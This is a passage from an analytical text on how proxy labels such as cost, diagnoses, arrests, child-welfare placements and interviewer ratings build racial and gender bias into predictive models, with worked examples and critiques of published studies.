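| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 4.4% | 3.4% |
| Most predicted conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 4.4% | 6.4% |
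| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions overall | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The second and third rows keep the actual enrolment rate at each score and change only which patients are enrolled. Random selection would have made the enrolled group 18.3% Black, compared with the actual 19.2%. The researchers conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but their test found no significant difference between the two figures (P = 0.83), so even this may overstate the correction. Choosing the patients with the most predicted conditions at each score would have raised the Black share to 26.9% and nearly doubled the amount of illness the programme covered.

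Enrolment depended on doctors' judgement, but also on which practice a patient attended, whether they lived in a nursing home and whether they had kept their insurance all year. The comparison therefore shows that the process as a whole did little to correct the scores, but not how well doctors would do if they alone decided.

### The manufacturer's replication

One objection to the study is that it covers a single hospital. Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst interviewed by Fierce Healthcare, asked whether the fault lay in the tool or in how one academic medical centre had used it. She said good practice is to choose patients using several kinds of information, not just cost.

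The manufacturer's own data resolve much of this objection. The researchers took no money from the company and had no contact with it until they had finished their analysis. When they shared their results, the company repeated the analysis on its national dataset of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. (This is a total across the dataset, not comparable with the hospital's averages of 4.8 and 3.8 conditions.) The confirmation is more credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a fault in its own product. It also shows that the gap between score and illness was not limited to one hospital, although the dataset did not include patients on public insurance.

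The company and the researchers then kept the sample, features and training process but replaced the label, future cost, with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, from 48,772 conditions to 7,758.

According to NIHCM's *Can We Improve Racial Equity When Targeting Care Management Programs?*, a summary by the foundation that funded the study, the new model included a prediction of how many chronic illnesses each patient would have in the next year. The measure of success was also a count of chronic illnesses. A model will usually look better when the test resembles its label, just as the original looked unbiased when the test was cost. The 84% reduction shows that a new label can remove most of the gap in recorded illness, but not that the gap in need shrank by the same amount or that any patient's health improved.

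### Whether a count of diagnoses measures need

The number of chronic conditions is itself a proxy, because it counts only what doctors have diagnosed. The Black patients in the sample were sicker than the white patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94). If their doctors missed more illness as a result, the true gap in health at the same score is larger than 26.3%, and a model trained on diagnoses would still give Black patients scores that are too low. The diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained on doctors' diagnoses made this error.

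The laboratory results depend less on diagnosis than a count of conditions does, and they capture severity, which a count ignores. A patient's blood sugar, for example, can be high whether or not anyone has diagnosed diabetes. All five biological measures were worse for Black patients at the same score. But a laboratory result exists only if a doctor orders the test. If doctors tended to test Black patients only when they were visibly ill, the averages would exaggerate the difference. Ruling this out would require testing a random sample of patients.

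The patients with the greatest medical need may not be the ones who would benefit most from the programme. Those with the most illnesses may be too ill for extra appointments to help, while someone with a single badly controlled condition might avoid a hospital stay. The researchers acknowledge that the real aim is to find the people the programme would help most, and that ranking by need assumes these are the neediest patients. The audit does not test that assumption. It shows that the algorithm ranked Black patients too low for their recorded health, but estimating how much the programme would have helped them requires evidence on its effects, ideally from a randomised trial.

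### The case for predicting cost

UnitedHealth's main reply, reported by Government Technology, was that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, and the defense is reasonable if a hospital wants to know which patients will be expensive. For that purpose, cost is the true outcome, and the scores predicted it almost equally accurately for Black and white patients.

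Hospitals with risk-based contracts have good reason to predict cost. The researchers themselves call cost a reasonable choice, since the programme exists partly to save money. It was also the industry standard. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

The argument is less convincing for this programme. Care management aims to prevent the crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on primary care and help at home. A hospital that wants to save money should therefore look for patients with high avoidable costs, and total cost is a proxy for those too. In the label experiments, the patients ranked highest by the total-cost model accounted for 18.7% of avoidable costs, and those ranked highest by the chronic-conditions model accounted for 18.2%. Choosing patients by health would have given up very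 little of the programme's potential saving.

The defence also depends on telling the buyer what the score predicts. In 2024, Obermeyer told the Senate committee that many developers still said their cost predictors predicted "health risks" or "health needs". A hospital that believes such a description has no reason to check whether cost and need diverge.

Burghard also said that Optum's product is a rules-based system, not artificial intelligence, while the researchers describe an algorithm trained on past costs. The distinction matters little for the bias, because rules chosen because they predict spending will also rank people by spending.

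### What regulators and companies did next

Regulators and senators reacted quickly. On 25 October 2019, the heads of New York's financial services and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, asking the company to show that Impact Pro did not discriminate or stop using it. They described the results as unlawful in New York, whether intended or not. In December, Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services. *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Wyden's office, lists UnitedHealth, Blue Cross Blue Shield, Cigna, Humana and Aetna as recipients of similar letters.

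The researchers offered other developers free help removing bias from their algorithms. They also released their code and a synthetic dataset that imitates the hospital's records, because privacy law protects the originals. Other researchers have since used the synthetic dataset to test statistical methods, but analyzing it can't independently replicate the study because the data reproduces patterns from the same patients.

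It is much less clear whether the product changed. Obermeyer described the aftermath at a February 2024 Senate Finance Committee hearing, the record of which was published as *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He had worked unpaid with the company's technical teams to rebuild the algorithm around a different outcome, and the new version was much less biased. But he did not know whether the company was selling that version or the original. He believed cost-predicting algorithms were still in use across the industry, and said none of the companies involved had publicly disavowed them.

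In his written statement, Obermeyer asserts more firmly that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today". He knows the industry well, but his oral evidence rested largely on the companies' silence, not on a new audit of their products. He also discloses in the statement that he co-founded a company that evaluates medical algorithms. At the hearing, the chairman gave a rough guess that 100 million patients were still affected. Obermeyer's own estimate was 150 million a year, and it referred to 2019.

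He also told the senators that the problem extends beyond race. Poorer, rural and less educated patients also face barriers to care that reduce spending on them, so a cost label should understate their needs too. However, the 2019 audit measured only the difference between Black and white patients.

The state of the market in 2025 and 2026 is harder to establish. In June 2026, the health policy organisation KFF released a podcast episode, *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, in which Obermeyer discusses how far the industry has come since the study. In November, Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias*, warned that health systems were adopting AI faster than they were building ways to detect unequal treatment, while the federal government was narrowing its requirements. Runquist advises them to demand transparency from vendors and to check for bias before buying.

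## Outcomes recorded only when an institution acts

Every patient in the audit of Optum's algorithm had a spending figure, though it was a poor measure of illness. But diagnoses and arrests appear in the data only if a doctor or a police officer acts, and developers often treat a missing record as evidence that there was no illness or crime.

### Two probabilities multiplied

The chance that the records show an event is the chance that it happens, multiplied by the chance that an institution records it when it does:

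P(recorded) = P(event) × P(recorded | event)

This assumes that nobody records events that never happened (wrongful arrests and mistaken diagnoses would add a second term). The label is biased if the last factor differs between groups.

Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases of a disease in group A and 50% in group B, and a clinic invites anyone whose predicted risk reaches 12%. The numbers are invented. A model trained on diagnoses, with features that reveal group, makes these predictions:

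| True risk | Prediction in A | Prediction in B |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% |
| 30% | 24% | 15% |

Members of group A get an invitation once their true risk reaches 15%, but members of group B need a true risk of 24%. The ranking within each group is correct because every risk in the group shrinks by the same proportion, so a developer who checked the ranking one group at a time would not notice the problem. The error also grows with true risk. In group B, it is 5 percentage points for someone with a 10% risk and 15 for someone with a 30% risk.

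### Diagnoses

The chance of a diagnosis varies between individuals as well as groups, and a model will use any feature that predicts it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs of this in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), where they used hospital records to predict which emergency patients would soon have a stroke. Earlier strokes and cardiovascular disease were among the strongest predictors, but so were accidental injury, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. The last three have no obvious connection with strokes, but they do show that a patient goes to the doctor. A stroke is recorded only if the patient seeks care and a doctor looks for it, so signs of heavy use of care can predict a recorded stroke even if they are unrelated to the risk of having one.

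The list suggests bias but does not measure it. An accidental injury could also be a sign of frailty. The estimates for colon cancer screening and sinusitis were not statistically significant, although *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) describes them as if they were. The paper raises a similar doubt about four widely used models that predict hospital readmission within 30 days. Readmission depends on insurance, willingness to seek care and the resources of local hospitals, as well as on health. Wang and colleagues found no validation study that compared these models' performance for Black and white patients.

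Data on Alzheimer's disease show roughly how much the probability that a case is recorded can vary. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer’s disease*, compared diagnoses among 97,403 patients of UCLA Health, a Californian hospital system, with estimates of how common the disease is among people over 65. The share of cases that doctors recorded is the second column of the table divided by the first.

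| Group | Estimated prevalence | Recorded at UCLA | Implied share recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10% | 4.3% | 43% |
| African American | 18.6% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 14% | 4.3% | 31% |
| East Asian | 7.4% | 3.9% | 53% |

African American patients have the highest recorded rate, yet doctors seem to miss more than two-thirds of their cases. The last column is approximate, because the prevalence estimates come from long-running studies of other populations, and UCLA's patients may be healthier. But Medicare claims show a similar pattern. African Americans are almost twice as likely as white Americans to have the disease but only 34% more likely to be diagnosed with it.

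Differences in testing between groups can bias labels, a problem that *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) calls "disparate censorship." Developers of sepsis prediction models, for example, often label untested patients as negative. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) notes that such a label may record the absence of a test rather than the absence of disease.

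*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared how often Black and white patients were tested at emergency departments in Boston and Ann Arbor. In Boston, 69.6% of white patients and 60.5% of Black patients had a complete blood count. The researchers then matched each Black patient with a white patient of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and the same urgency score from the triage nurse. The gap fell from 9.1 percentage points to 1.7. In the matched groups, 10.3% of white patients and 9.5% of Black patients had a blood culture, which doctors use to find serious infections. Black patients were more likely than white patients to have a troponin test, which checks for heart damage (19.3% and 17.2%). Results in Ann Arbor were similar.

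These gaps are small, and they don't show who received the right number of tests. *Race and Ethnicity and Diagnostic Testing for Common Conditions* (Ellenbogen, Weygandt and colleagues, 2024) covers 3.7 million emergency visits that ended in discharge with diagnoses such as chest pain or fainting. Black patients had lower odds of a related test, and the researchers suggest white patients may be getting unnecessary tests. If so, the labels could be fairly accurate, since testing more healthy people adds few positive results. Unequal testing biases the label when doctors miss a larger share of sick people in one group.

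### Arrests for violent crime

American courts use risk assessment tools such as COMPAS in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. These tools predict rearrest rather than reoffending. Because police have wide discretion over minor offences, researchers who check the tools for racial bias have tended to rely on arrests for violent crime, which many regard as a nearly unbiased record.

Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested that view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white. The reports give the offender's race even when police arrested nobody, so the researchers could calculate the share of known offences that led to an arrest for each racial group. The last column averages the gap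 within each state.

| Offence | Incidents | White offenders arrested | Black offenders arrested | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 9,181 | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% | 11 points |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% | 6 points |

Police arrested a larger share of white offenders than of Black offenders for every offence. The earlier COMPAS calculations assumed the opposite, that white reoffenders were the ones who escaped arrest. For robbery and assault in these states, a model trained on arrests would tend to understate the risk posed by Black offenders relative to white offenders.

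Much of the gap comes from where the offences took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, against 54% in the Nashville area. Police in each city arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and only 5% of those with white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the state's figure for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan. In most states, police agencies that dealt with a larger share of Black offenders made arrests in a smaller share of cases.

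Fogliato and colleagues also used regression to compare similar incidents, adjusting for factors such as weapons, injuries and whether the victim knew the offender. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white offenders in robberies and only 3% to 4% higher in assaults, with no significant difference for rape or murder. These estimates changed, and sometimes reversed, when the researchers varied the mix of incidents. For example, being white seemed to lower the chance of arrest in rapes and simple assaults with Black victims. The researchers conclude that no single number describes the effect of race.

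The low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders may arise because police put less effort into less serious crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help them. The data can't separate these explanations, and differences in how agencies record crimes could also contribute.

The police must also learn of an offence before they can make an arrest. In 2019 they learned of only about two in five violent victimisations, according to a national survey that the researchers cite. The recording probability is therefore the chance that the police learn of an offence multiplied by the chance that they then arrest somebody, and the study measures only the latter.

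A risk tool's label usually records whether a person had any arrest during a follow-up period. Someone who commits one assault has a 26% chance of arrest at the Memphis rate and a 54% chance at the Nashville rate. If each assault carries the same independent chance, someone who commits ten has a 95% chance of at least one arrest at the Memphis rate and an over 99% chance at the Nashville rate. Under that assumption, the label distorts comparisons between occasional offenders much more than between frequent ones. However, frequent offenders tend to face a lower chance of arrest for each crime, so the figures for ten assaults are probably too high.

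Rape leads to arrest much less often than assault, so a tool trained on rearrest can give sex offenders risk scores that are too low.

### Drug arrests

People who buy drugs don't report the purchase to the police, so drug arrests depend heavily on where officers look. *Association of Racial Disparity of Cannabis Possession Arrests Among Adults and Youths* compares arrest rates in 43 states. In 2019, Black adults were arrested at 4.5 times the rate of white adults in states that had neither legalised nor decriminalised cannabis, 3.5 times the rate in states that had decriminalised it, and 2.4 times the rate in states that had legalised it. Among young people in the legalising states, there was almost no difference.

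Differences in drug use are much smaller. *From punishment to treatment* (2014) cites survey figures of 10.7% for African Americans and 9.1% for white Americans. *Extra-Legal Contextual Factors, Judge Demographic Characteristics, and the Sentencing of Drug Crimes* (2026) states that patterns of use cannot explain why minorities are overrepresented in drug cases.

But cannabis use may be the wrong baseline for judging whether arrests are biased. In a national survey analysed in *Statistics on Cannabis Users Skew Perceptions of Cannabis Use* (2013), Black people made up 13% of the past year's cannabis users and 23% of those users' drug arrests, so Black users were arrested about twice as often as other users. They also made 24% of the purchases, so arrests per purchase were roughly equal for Black users and others. In these data, the arrest label is clearly biased as a measure of using cannabis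 but shows little sign of bias as a measure of buying it. Both arrests and purchases were self-reported.

Between 2018 and 2023, Memphis police cited or arrested Black adults for marijuana possession at 5.2 times the rate of white adults, according to a 2024 Justice Department investigation quoted in *Racial Disparity in Marijuana Arrests* (2026), a fact sheet from NORML, which campaigns for legalisation. The department withdrew its Memphis findings in May 2025, and the figure compares arrests per resident, whereas the assault figures compare arrests per known offence. Still, a model that predicts any new arrest combines drug arrests, which probably overstate Black offending relative to white offending, with arrests for assault and robbery, which may understate it. The direction of the net bias depends on the mix of arrests, which varies by place and over time. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Drug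 arrests stayed high even as imprisonment fell from 2009 to 2019* (2022) reports that drug arrests of Black people fell by 37% over that decade, more than three times the fall among white people.

### Child welfare

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016. When someone calls the county's hotline about suspected abuse or neglect, the tool produces a score from 1 to 20 to help staff decide whether to investigate. The outcome that matters is harm to the child, but this usually happens out of sight, so the first version predicted two other outcomes. If staff had decided not to investigate, the label was re-referral, meaning somebody reported the same child again within two years. If they had investigated, the label was placement, meaning the child went into foster care within two years.

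Both labels record what adults did about a family. In *Automating Inequality* (2018), the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the tool predicts the behaviour of callers, caseworkers and judges rather than abuse. Neighbours and professionals may report one family and ignore another that treats its children the same way. Poor families are also more exposed to scrutiny because they deal more often with public services that keep records and report concerns. Guerdan and colleagues note that such tools have also worried social workers, who may learn things from a phone call that are missing from the model's data.

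The developers, led by Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, defended placement as a serious outcome that requires a court's involvement. A later version of the tool dropped re-referral, the label more exposed to callers' prejudices. The developers also compared the scores with hospital records, which the child welfare agency does not produce, and reported in 2020 that children with high scores had more hospital visits for injuries.

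The hospital comparison is good evidence that the scores contain information about harm. It doesn't settle Eubanks's objection, because a score can rise with injuries overall and still be too high for families that people report more readily. Hospital visits also depend on whether parents seek care.

### Missing outcomes and changed outcomes

The placement label is also limited to families the county investigates, because the county can't learn whether investigating the others would have led to placement. Similarly, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail before trial never finds out whether that person would have returned to court. These are selective labels, as are job performance scores, which a company has only for the applicants it hired.

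Leaving out the missing cases does not solve the problem if the decision-maker used information that isn't in the data. Suppose a judge releases defendants who have a relative in the courtroom and detains others with the same criminal record. If family support makes people more likely to return to court, the released defendants will return more often than the detained ones would have. A model trained only on the released defendants will then overestimate how likely the detained ones were to return.

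Medical testing creates the same gap, since only tested patients have results. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, slides on heart attacks in emergency departments, Obermeyer treats untested patients as having missing results, not negative ones. In place of those results, he uses later adverse events among untested patients and natural variation in how often doctors test.

A decision can also change the outcome itself. Guerdan and colleagues give the example of a treatment programme that raises a patient's medical costs while improving their health, so the proxy and the true outcome move in opposite directions. Suppose also that 30% of a hospital's frailest patients would be readmitted without help, but calls from a nurse halve that rate, so the records show 15%. A hospital that trains a model on these records might conclude that the patients are low-risk and stop the calls,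 and readmissions would return to 30%. If the nurse had mostly called patients in one group, the label would also make that group look healthier than an equally frail group that received fewer calls.

### When selection reverses the bias

It seems obvious that a model trained on a prejudiced person's decisions will copy the prejudice. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove that under certain conditions the opposite happens. Their main example is police searches for contraband, such as drugs or weapons. An officer sees some things that reach the data (X) and others that do not (U), such as how nervous a person seems. R is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people, and Y is 1 if the person is carrying contraband. The officer searches if

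E[Y | X, U, R] ≥ c − τR

Here c is the threshold for searching a white person, and τ measures prejudice. A larger τ means the officer searches Black people on weaker grounds.

Suppose that half the people in each group seem nervous and half seem calm, and that 25% of the nervous and 5% of the calm carry contraband. (These numbers are invented, and everyone has the same X.) The true rate is 15% in both groups. A prejudiced officer searches only nervous white people but every Black person. What a model learns about each group depends on its label and on whose cases it includes:

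| Label | Cases in training | Prediction for white people | Prediction for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying contraband | Searched people only | 25% | 15% |
| Searched or not | Everyone | 50% | 100% |
| Found with contraband, with "no" for anyone not searched | Everyone | 12.5% | 15% |

The first model favours Black people because the officer searched them indiscriminately. The Black people in the data are therefore typical of their group, while the white people in the data had already looked suspicious. With an unprejudiced officer, the model would have predicted 25% for both groups. Rambachan and Roth call this effect of the officer's prejudice "bias reversal". The other two models reproduce the officer's prejudice. The third counts unsearched people as innocent, just as developers of medical models count untested patients as healthy.

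The argument also applies when prejudice leads to fewer labels. A manager who sets a higher bar for Black applicants hires only exceptional ones. A model trained on employees' performance will then predict high performance for Black applicants and recommend more of them than if the manager had been fair. A model trained to predict whom the manager hired will instead recommend fewer. Rambachan and Roth note that developers of hiring algorithms commonly use hiring decisions as the label.

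Bias reversal depends on several assumptions. The decision-maker must apply a different threshold to each group, know something relevant that the data omit, and otherwise judge risk accurately or make only random errors. Stereotypes that distort the decision-maker's estimates of risk could produce other results. The model must use group membership or features that fully reveal it, since otherwise the effect can go either way. Most importantly, the label must be accurate for everyone who has one, which it isn't if officers plant evidence or managers underrate the Black employees they hire. This condition is hard to meet in hiring, where the same managers often choose people and rate them.

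The researchers illustrated the result with New York City records of more than 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They treated the officer's stated reason for the stop as the hidden information and pretended that half of the searches had never happened. They varied how much the rule for choosing which searches to keep favoured searching Black people. As this simulated prejudice increased, fewer Black people were in the top half of predicted risk under the first label, and more were under the other two. The simulation confirms that the theory works with realistic features and a finite sample. But the researchers built the prejudice to match their model, so the simulation can't show how often real police behave that way.

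### When predictions steer the next round of records

When an institution acts on a model's predictions, its actions affect which labels it collects next. Suppose two districts have the same number of drug offences, and each officer makes ten drug arrests a year in either district. A city with 60 officers in the first district and 40 in the second will record 600 arrests in the first and 400 in the second. If it then assigns officers in proportion to predicted arrests, it will send 60 and 40 again, and each year's data will seem to confirm the last. If it instead sends 80 officers to the district with the higher prediction, it will next record 800 arrests there and 200 in the other.

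*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign et al., 2018) shows mathematically that this process can keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop, because they depend less on where officers are, but do not remove it. The loop in the example depends on counting total arrests rather than arrests per officer, which are the same in both districts.

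In medicine, the loop can lead to too few records instead of too many. Chang and colleagues warn that a model trained on unequal testing could underestimate risk in an undertested group, which would lead doctors to test it even less, though their study did not observe this. A similar loop can arise without a predictive model. *Unveiling the hidden burden* (2025) estimates that about 30% of cases of hypertension and diabetes in England go undetected, and notes that many countries distribute health funding according to diagnosed conditions. An area whose doctors miss more illness could therefore receive less money to find it.

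Hiring data have a similar asymmetry. An employer whose model overrates a group will hire some of that group's weaker applicants and discover the mistake from their performance. If the model underrates a group, the employer hires few of its members and collects little evidence that could correct the error.

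## Interviewer ratings as training labels

An employer has performance scores only for the people it hired, but interviewers can rate every applicant they interview, so ratings leave fewer gaps in the data. However, each rating is a person's opinion of a short conversation, and a model trained on ratings learns to predict those opinions.

Companies use such models to score asynchronous interviews, in which applicants record answers to set questions without an interviewer present.

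### From recorded answers to a score

In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations* (2020), Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal describe how their company, Aspiring Minds, built one of these systems. They collected 5,845 videos from 810 jobseekers, mostly in India, the UK and the US. Each jobseeker answered seven questions on a webcam, with 30 seconds to think and up to a minute to speak.

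Group differences can enter at this first step, because some people never record an answer. *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with real job applicants in the US. Of those invited to a recorded interview, 40% completed it, compared with 68% for a live online interview. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recorded interview. When applicants only had to click a link to stay under consideration, men and women were equally likely to do so.

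Next, people rate the videos. Aspiring Minds used 31 raters with experience in recruitment, training or workplace psychology. They scored four "social skills" (positive emotion, calmness, confidence and engagement) on a five-point scale. Bias can enter through the raters' prejudices and the choice of what to rate. If a job doesn't require visible confidence, even an accurate confidence score is a contaminated measure of who would do it well.

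The company gave each rater 50 trial videos and removed raters who disagreed too much with the others. Seven raters then scored each of the remaining videos. The company again removed raters who disagreed, and averaged at least five scores to produce each video's label. It dropped calmness, the trait on which raters agreed least.

Software then measured movements of the face and head 15 times a second, along with the rhythm, stress and intonation of the voice. Extracting these features can add errors that the raters never made. Booth and colleagues point out that software for recognising facial expressions is less accurate for people with darker skin.

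Finally, the company trained models to predict the average ratings from the features. On new candidates, the correlation between the predictions and the ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.68.

Singhania and colleagues checked the models for fairness by comparing predictions with ratings for each gender and race, and found mostly small differences. But a test against the ratings cannot detect bias in the ratings themselves. The researchers also compared the scores with interview results at three companies in India and China, and found correlations from 0.12 to 0.52. These results were also interviewers' opinions, and at one company staff had formed them by watching the same videos. The researchers left a comparison with job performance to future work.

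### Halo, anchoring and other rater errors

The halo effect is the tendency to let an overall impression influence every specific score. An interviewer who likes a candidate may rate them as calm, confident and engaged without judging each quality separately. In the Aspiring Minds data, ratings for most of the social skills correlated with each other at between 0.49 and 0.77, and ratings for calmness and confidence correlated at 0.90. The researchers suggest that people who are good at one social skill tend to be good at the others. The halo effect would produce the same pattern, so the correlations can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations. If a candidate's accent or face influences the overall impression, the halo effect spreads that bias to the score for every skill. An employer may then treat four low scores as separate pieces of evidence when they all reflect the same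 impression.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a first judgement. Avery and colleagues had four professional recruiters score applicants' answers to five questions. The first answer's score correlated with each later score at more than 0.80. For an AI tool that scored each answer separately, the correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. The recruiters' later scores also added almost nothing to the first in predicting who would find a new job. A halo effect could explain these results too. Anchoring produces label bias if the opening question suits one group better, because later answers do little to correct the first score.

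Raters may also prefer people who resemble them. Suppose each rater adds half a point for candidates from their own group. On a panel of four raters from group A and one from group B, the average score rises by 0.4 points for candidates from A and 0.1 points for candidates from B. On a panel with three raters from each group, candidates from both groups gain 0.25 points and the gap disappears.

Many raters use only part of the scale. In the experiment, nearly half of the recruiters' scores fell between 3 and 4 out of 5. This compression hides differences between good and very good candidates, but it isn't label bias if raters compress everyone's scores in the same way.

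The recruiters' scores also varied with the time of day, and later scores predicted new jobs less well. Because recruiters received the applicants in random order, this variation was random label error. It would become label bias if recruiters tended to score one group's interviews at a different time of day.

### What averaging removes

Averaging helps with some of these errors. We can write one rater's score for a candidate as

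rating = Y* + S + D

An interviewer's rating can be written as Y* + S + D, where Y* is the candidate's true ability, S is the error that all raters share about members of the candidate's group, and D is the remaining error, which varies between raters and averages zero. If D has a standard deviation of 1 point and the raters judge independently, the average of five ratings has a standard deviation of 0.45 points around Y* + S. With 100 raters, it is 0.1 points. But if S is −0.3 for one group, that group's ratings are still 0.3 points too low on average, however many raters there are.

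Singhania and colleagues found that adding raters beyond five barely made the average more stable. This shows that five raters were enough to remove most of D, but it does not measure S.

Shared bias can make ratings look more reliable. Suppose true ability and each rater's independent error both have a variance of 1, so that two raters' scores correlate at 0.50. If all raters then deduct one point from every member of a group that is equally able and makes up half the candidates, the correlation rises to 0.56, because the raters also agree about the deduction.

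Removing raters who disagree has a similar problem. If six raters mark down a regional accent and the seventh doesn't, the seventh is the outlier, though the bias would have to be large for that rater to fail the Aspiring Minds test. A diverse panel protects better, because biases that differ between raters can partly cancel out. The Aspiring Minds panel had nine white, nine Asian and nine Black raters, and four from other groups. Prejudices shared by people of every background would remain in the average.

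### Words, voices and faces

The choice of features also affects how a model treats each group. For *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) recorded mock interviews with 733 people, mostly university students, for a job as a manager or team leader. Trained research assistants, usually four per interview, rated each person's "hireability", meaning whether they would recommend hiring the person and whether they expected the person to do the job well.

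The researchers then selected 262 men and 262 women whose average ratings were almost identical, so a gap in average ratings could not explain any gap between men and women in a model's predictions. They trained one model on words, one on the sound of the voice, one on face and body movements, and a fourth on all three.

They also tried "gender-norming" the features, which means measuring each person's features relative to the average for their gender. For example, a man's vocal pitch counts as high or low only compared with other men's.

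In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that the model ranked people exactly as the raters did. The AUC measures how well a second model could tell men from women using the same features (guessing gives 50%). The selection ratio is the lower of the two genders' selection rates divided by the higher, assuming an employer takes the top 10%. US regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination.

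| Features | Correlation with ratings | AUC for gender | AUC after norming | Selection ratio | Selection ratio after norming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 0.45 | 73% | 99% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Voice | 0.35 | 99% | 69% | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Face and movement | 0.16 | 79% | 58% | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.46 | 98% | 99% | 0.76 | 0.81 |

Adding voice and facial features to the words barely improved the correlation but made selection less equal between genders. The model based on face and movement did worst on both measures. A ratio of 0.52 corresponds to choosing about 34 people of one gender and 18 of the other. Small departures from 1 mean little with so few places, since choosing 28 and 24 gives a ratio of 0.86.

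Norming barely improved the selection ratios, and it made gender easier to detect from words. The easier detection may come from how norming rescales the data. Suppose 10% of men and 20% of women use a certain word. After norming, every man who doesn't use it gets a value of −0.33 and every woman who doesn't gets −0.50, so a model can tell the person's gender from that number alone. This explanation is likelier than the one Booth and colleagues suggest, differences in how men and women speak, because those differences existed before norming too.

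Removing features that revealed gender worked better. The AUC of the combined model fell to 51% and its selection ratio rose to 0.87. The model had ranked women more accurately than men, with a correlation 0.09 higher, and this gap also disappeared. However, the overall correlation fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

All these results rest on the assumption that the ratings are correct. The researchers matched men and women on their ratings, not on their ability. If the raters had undervalued women, the women in the matched sample would be more able than the men, and a model that treated both groups alike would still be unfair.

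A companion study of 511 students shows that, without matching, a model can widen a gap in the ratings it is trained on. The raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men on hireability, but the model's predictions favoured women by 0.37 standard deviations. Selecting the top 10% by rating would have chosen men and women at equal rates, while selecting by prediction gave a ratio of 0.70 between their selection rates. Booth and colleagues suggest that the narrower range of the predictions, about 3 to 6 compared with 1 to 7 for the ratings, may explain part of this. When scores are closer together, a gap of the same number of points moves more people across the cut-off.

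Some researchers train models on much shorter recordings, such as the 15-second clips in the ChaLearn First Impressions dataset, which a competition in screening job applicants also used. Booth and colleagues note that almost none of the models trained on this dataset use what people say. Such models depend on voice and appearance, which predicted ratings less well in the mock interviews and revealed more about gender. People who rate such short clips also have little to judge besides appearance and manner.

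### Graders in two countries

In the Brookings Institution working paper *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022) examined whether raters' own attitudes affect their scores. They had two new groups grade 100 of the Aspiring Minds interviews: 926 American online workers, who did not need hiring experience, and 1,133 people in India who worked in or had experience of human resources. Each grader read, heard or watched three randomly chosen interviews and rated how likely they would be to hire each candidate, from 1 to 7. The graders also completed questionnaires about their attitudes and how they made decisions.

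In both countries, graders gave higher scores if they trusted their feelings, always looked for the best option rather than a good enough one, or believed in the superiority of their own culture. In India, stronger supporters of women's rights gave lower scores. Among the Americans, more patriotic graders gave lower scores, and those with more authoritarian right-wing views gave higher ones. The Indian results should be read with some caution because only 317 of the participants passed the survey's attention checks, although excluding the others reportedly made no difference.

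Because of these effects, the same interview can get a different label depending on who grades it. But most of them are differences in how generous graders are to all candidates, which add only random error to the labels if an employer assigns graders at random. The researchers found one strong effect that depended on the candidate's group. Among the Indian graders, but not the American ones, belief in cultural superiority affected the scores of male and female candidates differently.

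The working paper also concludes that the machine "corrects for" human biases. The researchers subtracted each human score from the machine's score for the same interview and found that the effects of the graders' attitudes had reversed. The subtraction itself guarantees this reversal, because the machine's score for an interview does not depend on who else graded it. If trusting graders score 0.5 points higher, the machine's score minus theirs must be 0.5 points lower. Replacing the machine's scores with random numbers would have given the same reversal on average.

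A similar problem affects a finding about gender. On video, the machine's score minus the human score was larger for male candidates, and the researchers suggest that the humans were favouring men. But by their own formula, a larger difference means that the humans scored men lower relative to the machine.

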